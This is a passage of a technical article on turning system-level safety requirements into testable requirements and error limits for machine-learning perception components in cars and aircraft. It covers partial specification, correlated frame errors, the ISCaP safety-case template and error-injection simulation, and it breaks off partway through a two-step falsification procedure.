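# Deriving test cases for AI components from system-level safety requirements

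## Why a trained model cannot be tested like ordinary safety software

A system-level safety requirement specifies what a whole vehicle, aircraft or device must do or avoid so that a hazard stays acceptably unlikely. Engineers divide these requirements among the system's parts. Each part's share, stated in terms of its own inputs and outputs, is a component requirement, and engineers derive the part's test cases from it. This method is decades old and works well for hand-written software. It works less well for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of hand-written rules, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images.

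### Testing an altitude switch

A small example illustrates the conventional method. *Developing High Assurance Avionics Systems with the SCR Requirements Method* (Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, 2000) specifies an altitude switch that powers up another avionics device when the aircraft descends below 2000 feet. The device is unnamed, but if it were a terrain alarm, the hazard would be an aircraft flying low with its alarm off. The system-level requirement would be that the alarm has power at low altitude, and the software's part of that requirement would be a short table of rules. The software waits in a standby mode. If the altitude drops through 2000 feet while the device is off and the crew has not set an inhibit signal, the software commands power on, then returns to standby once the device is running. The rules for faults require a warning light to come on if the device fails to start within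 two seconds, or if all three altimeters fail for more than two seconds.

A tester can write tests from these rules without seeing the code. If the aircraft descends from 2001 to 1999 feet with the device off and no inhibit set, the output must be "power on". If the inhibit is set during the same descent, the output must stay off. If all three altimeters are out for 2.1 seconds, the light must come on. A rule's precondition is the situation in which it applies, and its postcondition is what the output must then satisfy. The oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether an output passes. Here the oracle is trivial because the table gives one right answer for each situation.

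*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation developers judge whether software has been tested enough. They measure coverage, the share of a defined set of cases that the tests have exercised, in two steps. First, they check that every requirement has tests for normal and abnormal inputs, with a recorded link from each test back to its requirement (called traceability). Then they check which parts of the code those same tests ran. Code that no test reached is suspicious because it may do something that nobody asked for.

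For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The altitude switch's decision has three conditions, so four tests can show this, while testing every combination would take eight. The difference is much larger in real avionics, where some decisions have 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years.

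All of this is verification, the check that a product meets its written requirements. Validation is the check that the requirements themselves are right, and the altitude switch happens to illustrate the difference. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's table responds to the moment of crossing 2000 feet. If the crew has the inhibit on at that moment and releases it at 1500 feet, the device stays off until the aircraft climbs and descends again. Code that behaves this way passes verification. Whether an aircraft with a terrain alarm ought to behave this way is a matter for validation, and a tester who takes every expected output from the table will never find out. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for tuning a model on held-out data, which is a different activity.)

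### A pedestrian detector in its place

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) follows the process car makers use to turn hazards, such as the car hitting someone, into safety goals, then functional and technical requirements, and finally software requirements. The process fails at the last step. To meet the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", the software must turn a grid of pixel values into a yes or no, and nobody can write the rule for doing that.

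Salay and Czarnecki try a few rules for identifying a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is behind a signpost. "Less than 8 feet tall" is true of practically every pedestrian, but also of dustbins. The first rule also relies on words such as "leg" and "torso", which have no definition in pixels either.

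They first advise avoiding the problem where possible. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" is a stronger requirement than detecting pedestrians, since it covers every pedestrian, and engineers can specify it precisely and meet it with radar or lidar (laser ranging) and ordinary signal processing. This may be enough for simple collision avoidance, but not for a car that has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

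Where no definition exists, developers supply examples, and there is some disagreement about whether those examples can serve as requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues describe a network they built to read airport signs. They treat its datasets as high-level software requirements, reasoning that the data directly define what the system does. Salay and Czarnecki hold that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite, whereas a specification covers an unlimited number of inputs. A training set also may not represent the inputs the system will receive, tends to contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety, and becomes outdated as the world changes.

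The two positions are closer than they sound. Dmitriev and colleagues listed conditions for the images: three named airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and distances from 10 to 16 metres. They then tagged the images so that each one can be traced to the conditions it covers. Such a list describes an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system or component is meant to work. It doesn't specify the correct output for a new foggy image, which still has to come from a label.

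Labels are a less reliable test oracle than a table of rules. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Pedestrians are a more clearly defined category than web page types, so the figure probably does not apply to them, but a person half hidden behind a van in the rain is similarly hard to label.

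The second coverage check fails as well. An engineer can point to the line of code in the altitude switch that reads the inhibit signal, but no weight in a network corresponds to "wheelchair". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European Rotorcraft Forum, 2025) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% structural coverage. Full coverage is therefore no safeguard against behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, a network that had learned to find pedestrians by the painted crossing under their feet would still reach 100% coverage.

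Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the car industry's standard methods still apply when a model is unreadable or has no specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If the model has a specification but is unreadable, 97% of the testing methods still apply, compared with 26% of the methods for inspecting and analysing the software. If the model is readable but has no specification, about half of each group applies. These figures are their judgements of which methods remain usable, and do not measure how many faults the methods catch. By these estimates, a missing specification rules out far more of the testing methods than unreadable weights do, which is a good reason to work on the requirements first.

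### Counting errors

An altitude switch that fails one test in a hundred has a bug that engineers fix, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred may be the best anyone can build, so its requirement has to allow for errors and limit their rate. A false negative is a pedestrian that the detector misses, and a false positive is an alarm when no pedestrian is there. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives invented counts for three detectors on the same 10,000 images, of which 200 show a pedestrian.

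| | Detector A | Detector B | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, alarm (true positive) | 200 | 190 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, no alarm (false negative) | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| No pedestrian, alarm (false positive) | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| No pedestrian, no alarm (true negative) | 9,600 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Recall | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | 95% | undefined |
| All answers correct | 98.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

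The bottom row is nearly useless for safety, because a detector that never sees anyone scores the same as one that never misses anyone. Choosing between A and B is harder. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies. One of them asked about A's exact figures, a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, "would that be good enough?" That question can't be answered from the images. If each false alarm makes the car brake hard on an open road, A may cause rear-end collisions. B's ten misses could be ten people, each missed for one video frame and detected in the next, or one child missed for ten frames in a row.

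The average can also hide errors that are concentrated in one condition. Suppose 40 of the 200 pedestrian images come from night driving, and all ten of B's misses are among them. Recall at night is then 75%. A slice is a subset of the test data that shares a condition, such as night driving, and that testers score separately.

### Partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki's remedy is to write down whatever can be written down. A partial specification is a constraint that every input and its output must satisfy, even though it does not single out one correct output for every input. With *F* for the model and *I* for an input, it has the form:

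for every *I*: if *I* satisfies the precondition, then the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies the postcondition.

The failed definitions of a pedestrian are still useful in this form. If the image shows a complete standing figure, the detector must report a pedestrian. If the only object in view is taller than 8 feet, it must not report one. Knowledge of the surroundings can add constraints, for example that a figure inside a shop window may be a mannequin.

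Another kind of constraint is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way: *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), where *g* might shift the image by one pixel, add snow or dim the light. Testers like invariants because the oracle doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. It only compares the model's outputs for the original and changed images.

Invariants need preconditions. If a detector's answer had to stay the same whenever any image shifted one pixel to the right, repeated shifts would eventually move the pedestrian out of the frame, and the detector would have to give the same answer with the person and without. The tester therefore has to add the precondition that the person stays in view. Even then, a detector that always answers no passes every invariance test. Invariants are necessary conditions for correct behaviour, so failing one exposes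 a fault, but passing them all does not show that the model is good. For that reason, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, together with a separate set of requirements on the data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also regard partial specification as the workable approach, but they concede that it is hard to say when one is sufficient, and they look to monitoring during operation to cover what the specification misses.

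Tests derived from any specification can miss situations that its writers left out. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the crash investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times, and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's. Tests based strictly on that design would have included no jaywalkers, so the software could have passed them all.

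### Where the breakdown stops in practice

Participants in all seven group interviews that Habibullah and colleagues held between December 2021 and April 2022 discussed breaking requirements down from system to component. At the upper levels, this still works much as textbooks describe. One participant started from a top requirement of no more than one collision in a billion hours and divided it among successively smaller parts of the architecture. Another described dividing the task among several sensors and algorithms, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian and each needs to meet only a reasonable requirement of its own.

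The participants were less sure about lower-level requirements. One could work out from the function roughly what accuracy the perception software needs, but not how precisely annotators must draw the boxes in the training images, because that depends on how the software works inside. The requirement also passes through several teams on the way, and details get lost. Another participant asked how to define coverage of child pedestrians, whether by their size in the image, their surroundings or the variety of children. A third warned that a slight error in the data or calibration can make the system fail completely rather than only lose some quality. One had given up on the classical approach, saying that "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and preferred to begin with a rough set of requirements and learn the rest through testing.

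The 19 interviewees were recruited largely through the Swedish car industry and the researchers' own contacts, so they cannot represent the whole field. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports similar findings from later interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers, held between March and June 2025, although it too drew mostly on companies in Sweden. It found that written requirements drift away from what the retrained models actually do and that software updates arrive faster than teams can check them, so even a good breakdown of requirements goes out of date.

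Engineers who want tests for a learned component therefore start from the hazard and work out which model errors could cause it. They set limits on the size and duration of those errors, such as how far a lane-centring system may misjudge its position, and check the limits by simulating the whole system. Next they divide the ODD into cases, produce inputs for each case, decide how to judge the outputs, and set the pass marks and the number of tests. They also need to explain the failures, because the explanation of one often leads to further cases. A model can pass for the wrong reasons, so they test whether it relies on the right features. For a few properties, they can use formal verification to get a proof instead of relying on a sample of tests. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor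 must be able to check it, and the developers must keep it valid each time the model changes.

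## Turning a system hazard into measurable requirements on the model

Lane centring is a convenient example for tracing a hazard to a model because the hazard is simple and depends heavily on a learned component. The system steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane, and if it misjudges where the lane is, the car drifts out. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, analysed the hazards of a generic lane-centring system and derived 5 safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements for the system. The study covers only the concept phase of development, so it does not derive requirements for a neural network.

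*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on a model's accuracy, recall and precision from one lane-centring requirement. The upper levels of the derivation hold up fairly well, but the lower ones do not, mostly because of the question of how likely the model is to be wrong in one camera frame if it was wrong in the previous one.

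### From the lane to the camera frame

The car in this case is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres a second (about 112 km/h) on a US highway with 3.7-metre lanes. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker combines these detections over time to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller turns the estimate into a steering angle.

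The system-level safety requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, in all conditions of the ODD, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception, meaning the network and the tracker together with some image processing, gets just under half of that budget, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. It has two requirements to meet:

- The error in the car's estimated lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
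- When the tracker has no new detections and extrapolates from old ones, it must not do so for more than 0.94 seconds.

Shahbeigi and colleagues treat 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies a camera running at 100 frames a second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

An engineer can test the position requirement by comparing the estimate with an accurate reference and counting frames. The 0.66-metre threshold is also plausible, since a centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side. But the requirement doesn't limit the size of an error that lasts 143 frames or fewer, and a single good frame resets the count. Suppose the estimate is 3 metres out and the controller responds with 3 m/s², the maximum acceleration assumed in the case. A centred car would then reach the edge of its lane in about 0.8 seconds, well before 143 frames have passed.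 A real controller would probably steer more gently, but an engineer can't judge the 143-frame limit without knowing how it steers.

The network itself must meet four component requirements. They cover the position error of the markings it detects, false detections, missed markings, and long runs of frames without any detection. Anything shorter than 30 centimetres does not count as a marking, which excludes road debris and flecks of worn paint.

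Any run of frames without a detection must be shorter than 94 frames, to match the tracker's 0.94 seconds. The count includes both frames in which the network missed a marking and frames that had no marking to find, because the tracker receives no detection in either case. This suits the hazard, but it means the network can break its requirement without making a mistake. If the paint has worn away for 30 metres, about 97 frames pass without a detection. Part of this requirement therefore belongs outside the network's specification, for example in an ODD that excludes such roads.

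### A template with fields for errors and time

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence pattern. Under one common pattern, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), the requirement on the lane detector would be that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send the positions it has detected to the tracker. A detector that sends wrong positions meets this requirement, because the sentence has no place for limits on how large the errors are, how often they occur, or how long they last. Shahbeigi and colleagues also find FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in structured language, insufficient because its template suits components that behave deterministically. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, calls for safety requirements on the model but gives little help with writing them.

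Their own template extends FRET's. The table lists its fields, with example entries based on the perception requirement.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | Situation that triggers it | Lane markings are present |
| Metric | Measurable quantity tied to the model's output | Lateral error of the detected markings |
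| Relation and acceptance criterion | Limit on the metric | Shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | Number of inputs over which testers judge the output | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may violate the limit | The network's share of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold | Always, or at least 90% of the time |

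The context and condition form the precondition, and the metric and its limit form the postcondition. The context field holds one "partial operational domain" at a time, such as a sunny motorway, and engineers add further domains until they cover the whole ODD. The input number is the most valuable addition, because the writer must decide whether the hazard comes from one bad frame or from a hundred in a row. Confidence is the least clear field, because its definition mixes two different quantities, the share of the time that a condition must hold and the uncertainty about the requirement itself.

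### Where the numbers do not follow

Developers usually test machine-learning models on labelled images, so the last step is to translate the component requirements into scores on such images. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995, and an average mean squared error below 0.66 metres for the markings the network correctly detects.

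To set the accuracy requirement, they start from a budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a failure lasting 143 frames. Because errors tend to persist, they assume that the probability of an error starts at *p* and grows by 5% with every frame. They report that *p* must then stay below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They nevertheless adopt 0.889, arguing that other parts of the architecture and the offline validation results make up the difference. They show no calculation for this step, although it raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%.

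The 0.027 has problems of its own. It comes out if one multiplies the 143 probabilities together:

*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

However, at 5% growth a probability of 0.027 passes 1 after about 74 frames and exceeds 27 by the last frame. If each probability is capped at 1, the same calculation gives *p* = 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76. The 5% is also an assumption, not based on any measurement.

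The calculation also changes the unit of time. The perception budget is per hour, but the calculation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs end to end, so at that rate perception would fail about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, about 320 times its budget.

The recall and precision limits use the derived error rate of 0.027, not the adopted 0.111, together with a ceiling of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection. That ceiling follows from the 94-frame limit only if errors are independent between frames (0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰), so the derivation assumes independent errors here but persistent errors elsewhere.

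The separate accuracy limit of 0.889 is also redundant, because any detector that meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy above 0.905. Yet such a detector may fall far short of 0.973. In 1,000 frames that nearly all contain a marking, a detector could find 907 markings, miss 89 and report 4 that do not exist. It would meet the recall and precision limits with an error rate of 9.3%, more than three times the 2.7% used to derive them.

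The limit on the squared error is given in metres but should be in square metres. Read as 0.66 m², it allows a root-mean-square error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement permits. Squaring the limit to 0.44 m² corrects this, but a bigger problem remains, because an average does not limit runs of bad frames. For example, if the position is wrong by 2 metres for 200 consecutive frames and by 0.1 metres for the rest of a 100-second drive (10,000 frames), the mean squared error is only 0.09 m². The model would pass easily even though the car had probably left its lane.

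### Errors that persist

If errors in different frames were independent, long runs of them would practically never happen. A detector with the adopted error rate of 0.111 would fail on every frame of a given 143-frame run with a probability of 0.111¹⁴³, or about 10⁻¹³⁶. Almost all the risk therefore comes from correlated errors, where one bad frame makes the next more likely. The table shows how much the answer depends on this correlation. Every row uses the same budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run of 143 frames.

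| Assumption about errors | Highest permitted error rate per frame | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability grows 5% per frame and stops at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Probability grows 5% per frame without a ceiling, as published | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| An error in the first frame always lasts the whole run | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

No accuracy figure can stand in for the perception requirement, because accuracy does not measure how errors cluster.

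Failures cluster because their causes last. A low sun or a patch of wet road stays in view for many frames, and a network that misreads one image will probably misread the nearly identical next one. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for laser-based object detectors, adds that failures often develop gradually, as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades. Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that a systematic failure can persist with certainty and that probabilistic guarantees alone do not address it. They want engineers to repeat the safety process whenever validation finds a reproducible failure.

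Simulations suggest that the length of the gaps between detections matters more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated car that follows another vehicle using an imperfect detector. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75% of frames, but further improvement made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

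A requirement can limit the gaps directly. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026), a paper on software that follows objects through video, counts failures as unbroken runs of bad frames. It concentrates on runs of a second or more because shorter ones often resolve by themselves. For the lane detector, testers could likewise play recorded drives through the network and tracker and count the runs of more than 143 frames in which the error stays above 0.66 metres. This test uses the perception requirement as it is, without translating it into accuracy.

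*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) sets limits for a network that spots No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn a distracted crew. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules allow once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it, to set a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. The aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

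The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. This stays within the budget up to *p* = 0.124, and Pai adopts a limit of 0.1. At that limit the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably inside the budget. But if the network sees a given sign either in all 12 images or in none, the probability of missing it is simply 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

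Pai concedes that consecutive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence when setting the requirement, though not when verifying it. Verification must use realistic sequences. This defence works only if testers also check the budget for whole signs. If they check only the 10% limit per image, a network that misses every image of one sign in ten will pass.

### ISCaP: from a crash to the misses that cause it

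*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) connects the system to the model through the specific errors that would cause a crash. Its Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for a safety argument in which mathematical inequalities link each level to the one below, and evidence such as test results is used only at the lowest level.

The building block is a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Engineers treat the acceptable probability of a crash caused by misperception as a risk budget. They divide it among the patterns and keep a remainder for crashes that no pattern covers. Each pattern's share must be at least as large as the product of three bounds:

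P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The middle factor depends most on the model. Engineers split it by conditions that affect perception but not the car's driving, such as crowded scenes or poor light. They then use a formula called the linking expression to relate it to the error rate in single frames. Only hazardous errors count towards that rate, so missing a parked car on a side street does not raise it.

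Salay and colleagues apply this to a car that has to stop behind a stationary one in a city. The car drives at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, at 10 frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or about 5 frames, and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The tracker drops a car only after 9 consecutive misses, so the detector's first misses do not interrupt braking. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, and the whole approach lasts at most 55. If misses are independent, the linking expression has the same form as Pai's formula, with 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

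On test data with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses 6.7% and 11.0%. The linking expression gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for the error pattern in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones, or about 10⁻⁴ overall after weighting by how common each kind of scene is. The calculation also assumes a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash every time the pattern occurs, which gives an upper bound on the crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 10 frames a second, that is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 125 hours of driving.

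This is a cautious upper bound on the crash rate. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the pattern's probability, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Using the measured rates without the allowance for sampling uncertainty would lower the probability about 170-fold. The easiest way to lower the bound is probably to test on more crowded scenes rather than change the detector.

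The independence assumption is a more serious weakness. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable for typical cars, but they accept that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand is of a kind the detector never recognises, that alone adds 10⁻³ to the probability of the error pattern, ten times the total they calculated. Salay and colleagues suggest separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars.

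### Comparing the two methods

The lane-centring case and ISCaP both have difficulty relating errors in single frames to errors across a sequence of frames. ISCaP handles this better because its assumption about correlation is in one formula, which engineers can replace once they have measured how long errors last. The lane-centring case has conflicting assumptions in several limits, and finding them takes some recalculation.

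The lane-centring case covers missed markings, false detections and position errors, whereas the ISCaP study covers only misses in one scenario and leaves the rest of the budget blank. The lane-centring template also states the time window in the requirement itself, where a tester will see it. Engineers could reasonably take the wording from Shahbeigi and colleagues and the chain of probabilities from Salay and colleagues, and base the linking expression on measured run lengths.

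*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which assign to each true state of the car a set of outputs that the perception module may produce. These contracts use no probabilities. Researchers have built them from data for lane keeping and used them to prove that the car stays in its lane. The proof covers every sequence of outputs within the sets, so correlation between outputs does not affect it. The proof holds only in conditions where the module's outputs stay within the sets.

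### Common mistakes

One mistake is to take the target from a benchmark. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a stop-sign detector under the car industry's specification for AI safety. The safety requirements are sensible. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report one that isn't there. The model requirement then replaces these with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard benchmark score that combines recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes fit. Hawkins notes that developers still have to justify the 0.90, and that may be impossible. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores about 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement.

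Another mistake is to ignore context. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates from recordings of German motorway traffic that cars spend about 20% of their time in situations where failing to see the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. The share is 31% at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h, so the same miss rate carries different risks at different speeds. *LSM* (2024), a proposal for scoring lane detectors, argues that even a lateral error in metres cannot establish safety, because that measure leaves out the vehicle and the scene.

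A requirement on a model's error rate can easily leave out how long each error lasts. Oboril and colleagues count every frame as a new situation, and they note that in 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses lasting 5 frames each both give an error rate of 0.5. In their test, a detector made 3 severe misses lasting 17 frames in total over 1.4 hours. That is about 12 errors an hour counting frames (the paper prints "per second" by mistake) and about 2 an hour counting misses.

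Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse ISCaP's stopped-car scenario with a camera-based detector. They repeat that the tracker tolerates 9 misses and that a crash requires 5 more, but their calculation uses the single-frame miss rate, about 0.23, and treats each miss as a crash. The resulting bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or 18 crashes an hour at 10 frames a second. Even this high bound may be too low, because if misses are independent at that rate, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is roughly 0.4, well above the 0.23 they used.

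## Simulating the whole system to set and check the model's error limits

Limits derived on paper, such as the 143 frames in the lane-centring case, depend on how the rest of the system reacts to an error, which engineers often have to guess. They can instead use error injection, also called fault injection, in which they simulate the whole system, feed errors of known size into it, and see which ones lead to a hazard. This replaces guesses about the controller and the brakes with a model of them, so the accuracy of the limits depends on the accuracy of that model.

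### How many frames a braking car can afford to miss

An example with invented numbers shows what a simulation has to work out. A car drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in the road. Its camera takes 30 frames a second, and the detector can first recognise the pedestrian at 35 metres. To avoid braking for false alarms, the tracker requires 5 detections in a row. Computation and the build-up of brake pressure together take another 0.5 seconds, after which the car slows at 7 m/s².

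The braking distance is 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres. That leaves 21 metres, which the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Subtracting the 0.5-second delay leaves 1 second, or 30 frames, for perception. The last 5 of these must be detections, so the detector can miss the first 25. In general, the number of misses the car can afford is

*f* × ((*d* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v* − *t*) − *k*, rounded down,

where *f* is the frame rate, *d* the detection distance, *v* the speed, *a* the deceleration, *t* the delay and *k* the number of detections the tracker needs.

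| Situation | Braking distance | Time left for perception | Frames | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 14.0 m | 1.00 s | 30 | 25 |
| Pedestrian first recognisable at 30 m | 14.0 m | 0.64 s | 19 | 14 |
| Speed of 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 20.6 m | 0.34 s | 10 | 5 |
| Wet road, deceleration of 4 m/s² | 24.5 m | 0.25 s | 7 | 2 |
| Wet road at 17 m/s | 36.1 m | None | None | Car cannot stop in time |

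On a wet road, the limit falls from 25 frames to 2 with the same detector. At 17 m/s on a wet road, even a perfect detector can't prevent the crash, so the solution is to lower the speed rather than tighten the requirement on the model.

The formula covers only an unbroken run of misses at the start. A detector that misses every fifth frame has a recall of 80%, but it never produces 5 detections in a row, so the car never brakes. If the pedestrian moves or the detector also misjudges distances, no simple formula exists and engineers have to simulate.

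### Injecting errors into driving scenarios

Singh, Hari and colleagues, in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), propose a general method based on the car's world model, which contains the car's own position and the types, positions and speeds of surrounding objects. At each time step, the simulator adds an error to the true world model and passes the result to the car's planner. The planner steers or brakes, everything moves, and the next step begins. A run is safe if the car never comes within a set distance of another object. The method uses only scenarios that are safe without errors, so the injected errors must cause any failure.

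Each run tests one sequence of errors. After many runs, engineers can draw an approximate boundary between the sequences that ended safely and those that didn't. Singh and colleagues call this boundary the safe contour, and it describes how accurate the model must be in that scenario.

The difficulty is the number of possible sequences. A ten-second scenario with 10 steps a second and 5 objects, each with 4 attributes, has 2,000 separate error values. Trying only two sizes for each would take 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest several shortcuts:

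- Leave out physically impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, which the system can catch by other means.
- Inject errors only for objects that could plausibly hit the car.
- Skip runs that a quick safety score predicts will end like earlier ones.
- Use a simple simulator that models only movement and passes the world model straight to the planner, which could cut a ten-second scenario to a few milliseconds.

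They also suggest bounding the search by finding the largest safe error in each value when the other values have no error. These separate limits can't be combined into a requirement. In the braking example, the car avoids the pedestrian with either 25 missed frames or a detection range that is 5 metres short, but with both it hits the pedestrian, because the shorter range allows only 14 missed frames.

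To make the contour testable, Singh and colleagues express it as limits on the error in the car's estimate of its own position, lengthwise and sideways, and as distances to the front, rear and sides within which the detector must correctly find every object. Each limit can be traced to a simulated scenario that ended badly. Testers can then run the real perception software in the same scenarios to check that it stays inside the contour, although this is slower. The proposal contains no experiments, and it leaves open how to merge limits from many scenarios into a few requirements.

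Later work makes the injected errors more realistic. *PEM* (2023) describes perception error models, which engineers fit to data on a perception system's mistakes and then use to generate similar mistakes in simulation. This takes much less computation than rendering artificial sensor data for every frame. The experiments use separate error models for a camera, a lidar and the two combined. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a framework that injects six types of false perception. The framework is not tied to a particular sensor, so engineers can apply it to different vehicles.

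*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an emergency-braking study which argues that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error model reproduces the main features and probabilities of real errors. This is hard to do because the model must also reproduce how missed detections cluster.

### Searching where an error would matter

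Injecting errors at random is an inefficient way to find system failures. *MoDitector* (2025) reports that random noise added to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules rarely caused the whole system to fail, except at extreme levels. Most errors occur when the car has room to recover, so a search for failures has to concentrate on the moments when it doesn't.

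Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, find those moments before they look at the model. Falsification means searching for a case that breaks a requirement, without any promise of a proof if the search finds none. Their example is an emergency-braking system whose radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on an image classifier to report whether a car is ahead. The requirement is that the distance to a stationary car ahead stays above zero. The starting speed can be anything up to 40 mph, the starting distance anything up to 60 metres, and the camera image any picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. Nobody can search all those pictures, so the method splits the problem:

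1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier. If the car crashes from some starting speed and distance, the classifier is not to blame.
2. Simulate it again with a classifier that is always wrong. If the car still stops in time, the classifier's answer is taken not to matter there.
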